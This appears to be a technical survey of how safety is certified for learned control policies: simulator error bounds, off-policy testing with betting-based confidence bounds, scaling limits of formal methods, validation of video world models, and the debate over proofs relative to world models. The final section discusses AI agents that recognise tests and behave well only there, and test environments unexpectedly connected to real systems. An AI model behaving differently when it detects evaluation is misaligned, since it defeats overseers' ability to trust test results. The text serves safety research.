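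In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment, and 0.0000 in all ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias. These large shifts reduced the success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50%, below the certificate's guaranteed minimum of 58%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the certificate still covered them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method behaves in borderline cases, where an engineer would need it most.

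The second experiment, also in simulation, used MountainCar with noisy images. The certified success probability was 0.9991, but it applied to starting points such as one where the car is already moving at top speed a few steps from the goal.

The reported confidences are medians over all tiles, so half of the tiles may have a lower value. The median can reveal large changes, but it is not the probability that the certificate is valid. Peper and colleagues chose it because tiles with few data points make the lowest value very small and unstable. Their theorem, however, applies to what they call their most conservative method, which uses the lowest value. Even the lowest value seems too high, because the certificate holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals in every tile at once, and the method calculates each tile's probability separately. If that probability were 0.99 in each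 of the 576 tiles of the first experiment and the tiles were independent, the probability for all of them together would be 0.003.

Wider intervals raise this confidence but lower the certified probability. Tile size also affects both. In the waypoint task, halving the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the certified probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 and lowered the median confidence from 0.46 to 0.41.

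### Testing a new policy on an old policy's runs

With paired runs, the engineer has to run the policy on the real system thousands of times before knowing whether it is safe. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, avoids this if a safe policy is already in operation. It uses only real runs of the existing policy (the baseline) to test a new candidate trained in a simulator.

This is possible because the same real environment would respond to both policies. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. In the ratio between the two policies, the unknown transition probabilities cancel. What remains is the importance weight

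ρ(t) = product over i from 0 to t of π̃(a_i | s_i) / π(a_i | s_i)

where π̃ is the candidate and π the baseline. If every cost in a baseline run is multiplied by its weight, the average equals the candidate's expected cost.

For example, suppose the baseline accelerates with probability 0.2 and brakes otherwise, while the candidate accelerates with probability 0.3. Accelerating causes a collision one time in ten, and braking never does. The baseline therefore collides with probability 0.02 per decision. Weighting each of its collisions by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 gives 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03, which is the candidate's collision probability. The calculation does not use the simulator, so the simulator's errors cannot invalidate the result.

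However, the baseline has to choose its actions at random, with some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. If the baseline never accelerates, its runs contain no information about what happens when a robot does.

The weights can also become very large. Ten accelerations in a row have a weight of 1.5^10 ≈ 58, so a few unusual runs can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weight at a fixed value, e ≈ 2.72 in the experiments. It caps the product, not each factor. Capping each factor at 1 would prevent the estimate from ever exceeding the baseline's expected cost, so a dangerous candidate would look as safe as the policy it replaces.

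### A test that can stop at any time

Dejavu promotes the candidate if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is below a limit ℓ. Engineers would like to check this after every batch of runs and stop once it passes. They can't do this with an ordinary confidence bound, because each additional check gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck.

A betting argument solves this problem. Rescale the weighted cost of a run to a number Y between 0 and 1, and let m be the limit on the same scale. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that costs will be below the limit. Each run multiplies the capital by

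1 + λ · (m − Y)

where the gambler fixes the stake λ before the run. If the candidate's expected cost is at or above the limit, the bets do not make money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α, however long the gambler plays. So the test can stop the moment this happens.

A robot that receives regular software updates needs many such tests. If each has a failure probability of 0.05, these probabilities sum to 1 after 20 tests. Dejavu instead divides a lifetime budget α over an unlimited sequence of tests, in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share goes to the next test. This is valid because the proof only has to bound the probability of a first unsafe promotion, and every promotion before that was safe and used none of the budget. After a refusal, the next candidate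 can reuse the same runs.

In the experiments, the lifetime budget was 0.075, plus 0.025 for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The published schedule gives the first test a quarter of the 0.075, or 0.019, so the gambler's capital has to reach 53.

### Three benchmarks and their data costs

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. The "production" environment was the same simulator with different parameters, so again the tests involved no physical system. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the discount factor was 0.99.

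| Task | Unsafe step | Cost limit | How production differs from the training simulator | Production steps used, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | actuator gain 10–30% higher, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | touching a hazard or wall | 8 | actuator gain 10–30% higher, 10–35% less damping, actions arrive one step late | 8.65 million |
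| IcyLake | standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

For a robot that acts ten times a second, 9.57 million steps take 11 days of continuous operation. The baseline does useful work during this time, so the runs cost less than dedicated tests would.

Over 20 repetitions with different random seeds, Dejavu stayed within its failure budget on all three tasks. An older test of the same kind, high-confidence policy improvement, was also safe but hardly improved the policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which learns directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. However, 20 repetitions are too few to confirm the promised 10% limit on the failure rate, because even with no violations they would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 14%.

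*SPiDR* (2025), which trains only in randomised simulators, was also safe here but earned less reward than Dejavu. Tangri and Calliess report that it used no production data, but they chose the strength of its penalty for each task by trying several values in production and did not count those trials.

Dejavu needs so many runs because the possible cost of a run spans a wide range. In HalfCheetahVelocity, the capped and discounted cost of one run can be anywhere from 0 to 272, and the limit is 5. A run with no cost therefore raises the gambler's capital by less than 1%. Even a candidate that never exceeds the speed limit needs about 430 runs to pass the first test. A safe candidate with an expected cost of 3 needs more than 1,060 on average, which exceeds the budget of 1,024 runs for a single test.

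The guarantee covers expected discounted cost, but the same test could certify a reach-avoid probability if the engineer set the cost to 1 for a crash, ended the run there and dropped the discounting. Certifying a crash probability of at most 0.01 at the first test's confidence would take about 2,150 baseline runs for a candidate whose weighted cost is always 0. About 400 crash-free runs of the candidate itself would certify the same bound, so testing it without deploying it takes roughly five times as much data.

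### What the guarantee depends on instead of the simulator

A poor simulator makes Dejavu slower, but it does not make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass the test. The slowdown occurs because the simulator produces candidates that are either unsafe in production and fail the test, or barely safe and take longer to certify.

Other assumptions must hold instead. The first policy must be safe, either by construction or according to a confidence bound computed from its own production runs. The candidate must not have been trained or selected using the runs that will test it. The runs must be independent, start from the same distribution and take place in an environment that doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess call this last requirement a limitation, since many machines operate continuously without resets while their dynamics drift.

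To account for costs after the last recorded step, the method adds the largest amount they could contribute. For 1,000 steps this is a negligible 0.004, but for IcyLake, with 100 steps, the printed formula gives 36.6. That is far above the limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass. The certificate for IcyLake therefore makes sense only if the episode really ends after 100 steps and later costs are zero.

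The assumption most clearly violated in the experiments is that the weights never exceed the cap. Capping a weight lowers the estimated cost, so a policy can look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess measure the violation by the average capped weight, which would be 1 if the cap never applied. It was 0.98 for IcyLake, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.80 for HalfCheetahVelocity. If the last figure held at every step, their bound would allow the true cost to be 20 higher than the estimate, while the cost limit is 5. The actual bias is probably much smaller, because the weights spread out over time and discounting gives most importance to early steps. Still, the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, and the evidence that the promoted policies were safe comes from separate test runs in production.

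The cap also makes the horizon matter again. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices is 0.001 at every step, and treat the logarithm of the weight as normally distributed. After 1,000 steps, the average capped weight is about 0.71. A divergence of 0.0001 per step would keep the average above 0.99, but it limits the total variation distance between the two policies' choices to at most 0.007, or about one action in 140. Reaching a candidate that behaves very differently from the baseline would therefore take a series of small updates, each with its own test.

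## Whether the bounds say anything about large systems and long runs

Most of the certificates described so far cover a handful of state variables and a few dozen steps. A humanoid robot with 30 joints has at least 60 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and may run for hours. Its dangerous failures should be very rare, and it may steer by camera images. Each of these four differences affects the methods in its own way.

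| Method | More state variables | Longer runs | Rarer failures | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error bounds | Estimating ε takes more samples, because there are more possible next states. | The gap grows roughly as H · ε until it approaches 1. | H · ε has to be smaller than the failure probability of interest. | Total variation counts every pixel, so ε is usually close to 1. |
| Uncertainty sets | Every extra variable multiplies the number of cells. | Nature can choose a new worst case at every step. | The upper limit for an event stays above 0 even if it never occurs in the data. | Nobody can divide images into cells by hand. |
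| Simulation relations | The cost stays manageable only if the system splits into loosely connected parts. | The loss δ recurs at every step until the run ends. | H · δ has to be smaller than the failure probability of interest. | Someone must first work out which physical state each image shows. |
| Latent-space bounds | The number of codes can stay fixed, but more states then share each code. | Raising γ to cover longer runs increases the factor γ / (1 − γ) in the bound. | A rare dangerous state hardly changes the average loss. | The encoder accepts images but may discard a detail that matters for safety. |
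| Calibration on real runs | The required number of runs does not change. | Each run takes longer, and the deviation Δ may grow. | The required number of runs grows in proportion to 1/α. | Images do not matter if the score depends only on the robot's position. |

### Growth with the number of variables

Dividing each variable's range into 20 intervals gives 20³ = 8,000 cells for three variables and 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, for ten.

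| State variables | Cells | Memory for one 8-byte number per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 64 kB |
| 6 | 64 million | 512 MB |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 82 TB |
| 60 | 10⁷⁸ | no computer could store it |

Time is an obstacle as well as memory. With ten variables and a simulator that computes a million steps a second, drawing 1,000 samples per cell would take about 325 years for a single action. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out that the computation needed also grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. For example, ten settings for each of 30 motors give 10³⁰ possible actions.

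*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that constructs an interval MDP for a system whose equations and noise are both unknown. The tool requires a simulator that can start in any state and a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. For each cell and action, it runs the simulator for one step from many points in the cell. Around each resulting state, it draws a box containing every state that the same noise could have produced from elsewhere in the cell. The boxes then limit each transition probability in the same way as for the drone of unknown mass.

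The running example is a pendulum with two state variables, a grid of 200 × 200 cells and three possible torques. With the given constants, even a sample from a cell's centre produces a box about 1.4 cells wide and 1.6 cells high. No box fits inside a single cell, so every lower limit for a single cell is 0. A finer grid does not help, because the boxes shrink only as fast as the cells.

To reduce this problem, Badings and colleagues also bound the probability of entering a block of neighboring cells, such as 3 × 3. Many boxes fit inside a block, so the worst-case calculation can no longer assign all their probability to the most dangerous nearby cells. But a box wider than a cell in every direction touches at least four cells in two dimensions and at least 1,024 in ten dimensions.

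The simulator stands in for the real system here. The method could also use data recorded from a machine, but it would need a lot of data. The pendulum has 120,000 combinations of cell and torque. At 1,000 samples for each combination and ten samples a second, a physical pendulum would have to run for 139 days, not counting the time to put it into each starting state.

### Certificates without a grid

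An alternative is to find a formula that is provably a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability everywhere. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use polynomials for this. Let R(k, x) be a polynomial that stands in for the reach-avoid probability V(k, x) with k steps left. In a simplified version of their conditions, R is never negative and satisfies

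- R(k, x) ≤ 1 + a in the goal set
- R(k, x) ≤ a in the unsafe set, and R(0, x) ≤ a everywhere outside the goal
- R(k, x) ≤ (average of R(k − 1, x′) over next states x′) + b_k in all other states

If R(H, x) is at least g at every permitted starting point, then

reach-avoid probability ≥ g − a − (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_H)

This is the backward recursion with inequalities in place of equalities. The allowance a is needed because a polynomial cannot jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the goal. The allowances b_k add up over the run, just as one-step errors do. An optimisation program searches for the polynomials that give the highest bound and proves the inequalities by writing the differences as sums of squares.

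The largest examples have three variables. For a simplified aircraft, a single polynomial of degree 20 for all 20 steps gave a certified probability of 0.00. With a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each step, the certified probability was 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.99 for 30, which give the aircraft more time to reach its goal. Computing time rose from one minute for 10 steps to 19 minutes for 30. For the temperatures of three connected rooms, the certified probability for 10 steps was 0.74 and took 100 minutes to compute, while 82% of simulated runs succeeded. The simulations used the same equations as the proofs.

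A polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients in three variables, 8,008 in ten and about 91 million in 60. That is far fewer than 10⁷⁸ cells, but still makes a very large optimisation problem. A harder task may also need a higher degree.

Neural networks can represent certificates for many more variables. But *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that a learned certificate carries no guarantee by itself, because the network only approximately satisfies the required conditions. An engineer can then either verify the network, which requires tracking whole sets of states through its nonlinear layers, or test the certificate on sampled runs.

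Sampling can avoid exponential growth. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), some methods need a number of samples that does not depend on the number of state variables. However, they guarantee with high confidence only that the certificate's conditions hold outside a region of small volume, and they guarantee nothing inside that region.

In high dimensions, a region can fill a tiny fraction of the state space and still span most of each variable's range. Suppose the region without a guarantee is a cube that takes up one millionth of the state space. With three variables, it spans 1% of each variable's range. With ten it spans 25%, and with 60 it spans 79%. A robot could stay inside the cube for its entire deployment. The size of the region therefore matters less than the probability that the policy enters it, and estimating that probability requires running the policy.

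### Systems that split into parts

The largest certificates avoid a joint grid by exploiting independence. Wang and colleagues applied their multi-agent sums-of-products method to four package-delivery robots. Each robot has two coordinates, each divided into 1,200 cells, so the joint grid would have 4.3 × 10²⁴ cells and need about 10²⁶ bytes of memory. The products need at most about 37 MB at each iteration.

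For three sets of starting positions, the certified probabilities of completing the delivery within 20 steps were 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162. The robots were modeled by known linear equations, and no separate system was used to represent the real robots. The method requires that the robots not affect each other's motion, which excludes tasks such as two robots lifting a table together. Each robot chooses its action based on its own position and the stage of the task.

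Independence also doesn't stop errors from accumulating across agents. In a second example, 20 agents must all stay within a range, and each agent's simulation relation has δ = 0.0717. The probability that at least one agent loses its correspondence in a given step can be as high as 1 − 0.9283²⁰ ≈ 0.77. Subtracting this at every step leaves no guarantee after two steps. Wang and colleagues also have a version that subtracts δ for each agent separately, but after two steps it can certify a probability of at most (1 − 2 × 0.0717)²⁰ ≈ 0.045. The example used only 100 cells per agent. A finer grid would reduce δ, and it would be feasible because the method's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of cells per agent.

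The following non-vacuous certificates from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of the sizes that these methods have reached.

| System | State variables | Steps | Certified result | Part of the real system played by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four delivery robots (Wang and colleagues) | 8 | 20 | 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162 from three starting points | nothing separate |
| Benchmark with a robust invariant set (Wu and colleagues) | 6 | unlimited | at least 0.8 in 19% of the safe region | the same equations |
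| Cart and pole with a camera (Geng and colleagues) | 4, plus 96 × 96 pixels | 20 | 13% of successful starting cells passed at the 95% level | simulator with rendered images |
| Simplified aircraft (Mazouz and colleagues) | 3 | 30 | 0.99 | the same equations |

None of the four examples involved a physical machine. Three started from known equations in which at most the noise distribution was unknown. In the camera example, only the images came from a learned model.

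### What testing alone can establish

An engineer can also run the robot n times under realistic conditions, without using a model. If the runs are independent and none fails, the earlier bound for events that never occurred, ln(1/δ) / n, limits the failure probability to about 3/n at 95% confidence, because ln(20) is about 3.

This rule does not depend on the number of state variables, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a humanoid robot, provided the test runs come from the same conditions as later use. The robot needs 3,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate of 0.001, and three million to support a rate of one in a million. If a single run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

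The amount of testing required is impractical for the most serious failures. Suppose the goal is to show that a self-driving car causes at most one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would have to run for almost seven years without a fatal crash. Any change to the software would restart the count, unless the engineers had another argument that the change was harmless.

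### When a model can do better

A model can support a claim of a failure rate below 3/n only by adding information that is not in the test runs. The certificate then depends on that information, which is an assumption.

Counting steps instead of runs does not tighten the bound on the risk of failure in a run. A thousand runs of 500 steps contain 500,000 steps. If no failure occurs in any of them, the failure rate per step is at most about 3/500,000, assuming every step carries the same risk. The risk over a new 500-step run can then be as high as about 3/1,000, which is the same bound that counting runs gives.

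The number of matched trials limits how low a crash rate a simulator can be used to support. Suppose the simulator predicts a crash rate of one in a million, and its outcomes agree with reality in all of 3,000 matched trials. The two could still disagree in one run in 1,000, and each disagreement could be a crash that the simulator misses. The trials therefore support an upper bound of only about one in 1,000 on the real crash rate.

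Breaking a failure into independent causes can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to bound its rate. Suppose a vehicle fails to stop only if both of its brakes fail. About 3,700 successful tests of each brake show that each failure rate is at most 0.001, with a combined confidence of 95%. If the brakes fail independently, the rate at which both fail is then at most one in a million. Establishing this bound takes about 7,400 tests in total, compared with about three million if the brakes are only tested together.

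The saving depends on the assumption that the brakes fail independently. If frost disables both brakes at once in one stop out of 100,000, the real failure rate can be about eleven times the certified one. The separate brake tests can't reveal this, because they don't measure how often the brakes fail together.

Physical limits can also support a lower bound. If a governor prevents a robot from exceeding 0.1 m/s, the model can leave out every collision at higher speeds. The engineer then has to show that the governor works, which is easier than testing a neural network's behavior in every situation. The smoothness that DARSY assumes also provides information, except at a wall or a cliff.

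### Judging policies in generated video

For systems with rich observations, some developers now test policies in world models that generate video. A driving policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next camera images, and the policy responds to them. The result is a verdict such as "reached the junction without a collision".

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing in a generative world model reverses the usual relationship in simulation-based testing. Engineers normally use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted policy, but a generative world model is itself an unverified product of training. It also learns from records of particular drivers, so when a policy brakes or swerves in ways those drivers rarely did, the data cannot support the model's predictions. The coverage constant κ in the simulation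 lemma measures this problem.

They propose five levels of admissibility, each of which requires the evidence for the levels below it.

| Level | What the verdict may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | Nothing, because the world may only look plausible | Measures of image and motion quality |
| L1, action-robust | The simulated world responds to the policy's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos |
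| L2, envelope-declared | The verdict holds within stated conditions and a stated time | Limits on drift, and a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs |
| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | A procedure for assigning blame, calibrated on real failures |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Success in the simulator predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

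To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 commands, such as to turn or speed up. A separate neural network then estimated the car's path from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between generated and real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos in which the car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
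| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video than Epona, especially on a second measure that gives more weight to motion (51.6 against 86.1). Epona followed commands better on every measure. Someone choosing by image quality would therefore have picked the simulator that responded less accurately to the policy. Vista's limit of 1.6 seconds is also shorter than an emergency stop from 50 km/h, which takes about two seconds at a deceleration of 7 m/s².

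Oefinger and colleagues compared image quality with recorded driving and the other measures with the commanded path. They didn't compare the generated motion with a physical car's. The network that recovered the paths had an average error of 0.77 m on real video. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and size, so the comparison can't show why their rankings differ. Still, one such pair is enough to show that good images don't guarantee correct responses. Oefinger and colleagues place their results no higher than part of L2 because they had neither a detector for unfamiliar inputs nor measurements of real vehicle motion.

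A model that reached L4 would still not provide a certified probability. Suppose three policies crash in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The simulated and real rates correlate perfectly, so the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but it understates every crash rate by a factor of ten. A safety certificate also needs a bound on the difference between simulated and real crash rates.

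The October 2026 survey of world-model safety by Wang and colleagues identifies two requirements for treating an evaluation inside a world model as evidence. The simulated situations must cover the conditions in which the policy will operate, and the evaluator must be sufficiently independent of the policy. Some recent systems use the same network to choose actions and predict their results. If the training videos never showed ice, such a system may drive too fast on an icy road and also predict that the car will stop in time, an error that more simulated runs would only repeat.

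The survey also distinguishes what a model needs to complete its task from what it needs to be safe. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but require different actions to stay safe. For example, a delivery robot may have the same predicted arrival time whether it has just passed a child or a parked bicycle. A model trained only to predict arrival times may not learn to distinguish the two cases.

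### Agents that act on people and software

A general-purpose AI agent may negotiate with suppliers, change a company's software or answer customers' questions. Its environment includes people, programs and other AI agents, so it is hard even to define the model a proof would need.

Suppose a supplier starts making worse offers after noticing that the agent always accepts its third offer. An MDP of this interaction would need a state that includes what the supplier remembers and how it learns. Nobody has equations for either, and the supplier may change its strategy again next month. A software update can also change the transition probabilities suddenly.

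Errors in predicted text are also hard to measure usefully. If a simulated customer always answers "that works" and the real one always answers "sounds good", the total variation distance between their replies is 1, even though both agreed. An engineer can instead compare only relevant events, such as whether the customer agreed, but then has to decide in advance which events might matter. Real data can also be scarce, as in the *Memphis* example, which had five real cases.

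Some guarantees don't need a model of how other people will react, because they rely on limits on what the agent can do. If a payment program rejects every transfer above 1,000 euros, a proof about that program shows that the agent cannot make a larger transfer through it, whatever a supplier writes. The proof doesn't show that the purchase is sensible, or that the agent won't split a large payment into many small ones. A limit on the total would prevent the second problem.

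### The dispute over proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes extending formal guarantees to much more capable systems. Besides the world model, the approach needs a safety specification, which formally defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work in this direction in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme.

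The strongest argument in favor is that a proof can be trustworthy even when its author is not. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a small, well-understood program can check it. The world model and the specification are written down too, so other people can check them for mistakes. A neural network that has only passed many tests comes with no comparable list of assumptions to examine. Testing alone is also impractical for ruling out catastrophic failures, because under the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is very low takes too many trials without a failure.

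Critics object that nobody can validate a world model that covers every relevant effect on people and society. Results for much smaller systems support this objection. Samari and colleagues say the mismatch between a model identified from data and the true dynamics is difficult to quantify, and they consider identifying a model mainly suited to linear systems and particular classes of nonlinear ones. The 3/n limit also applies to comparisons of the world model with reality, where it limits what can be shown about the rate at which the model is wrong. A model that avoids mistakes by allowing every possible human reaction will usually include one that leads to disaster, so its certificate will be close to 0.

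Supporters can answer that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its set of possible futures contains the real one. For a drone, a range of masses is much easier to defend than an exact mass. This argument works when a few known quantities account for the uncertainty, but it is less convincing for a whole society, where the important possibility may be one nobody thought to include.

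They can also limit the task. A controller for a heating system or an electricity network has few inputs and outputs, physical laws constrain what they do, and engineers have decades of measurements. For such systems, the approach extends existing control engineering. But the approach then protects only against the effects of those outputs, and it does not show how to certify an assistant that can do almost anything on a computer.

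Another approach is to monitor the model during use and switch to a safe fallback when its predictions fail. Suppose the model predicts that a wheel slips with probability 0.01 per step, and the real probability is 0.05. A betting test like Dejavu's, with at most one false alarm in 1,000 uses, would detect the difference after roughly 170 steps, in which the wheel slips about eight times. This delay is acceptable if slips are harmless and the robot can stop, but monitoring doesn't help if the first sign of a wrong model is an accident or if no safe fallback exists.

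On present evidence, the proposal is plausible for machines that have well-understood physics and few connections to the outside world. The critics have the stronger case on general-purpose agents, because no published method bounds how far the people in a world model can differ from real people. Testing has its own difficulties with such agents, so it is not a sufficient alternative.

### Recognised tests and missing connections

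An AI system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The 3/n rule then applies only to its behaviour in tests. If an agent recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, 3,000 successful runs provide no information about what it does in ordinary use. Paired runs and conformal bounds have the same weakness.

A proof can be stronger than a test when a network might be able to distinguish tests from real use. Bacci and Parker's method, for instance, establishes which action a network takes for every observation in a box, so the result holds even if the network can make that distinction. However, the proof covers only observations that the model includes. For a network that reads arbitrary text and images, nobody can yet enumerate or bound the clues that might distinguish a test.

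The test environment can also differ from its description. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that test environments it had believed to be isolated were connected to real systems. A model of an isolated environment assigns a probability of exactly 0 to the agent reaching an outside computer. A verifier that uses this model will prove that no sequence of actions harms an outside computer, however many sequences it examines. The omitted connection has the same effect as the omitted wall on the cart's track, and reducing the one-step error elsewhere in the model would not repair the proof.

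Engineers can check some of these zeros directly by listing the network interfaces, disconnecting the cables and trying to reach an outside address from within the environment. This is much easier than predicting what an agent would do with an open connection, though they have to repeat it whenever someone changes the configuration.
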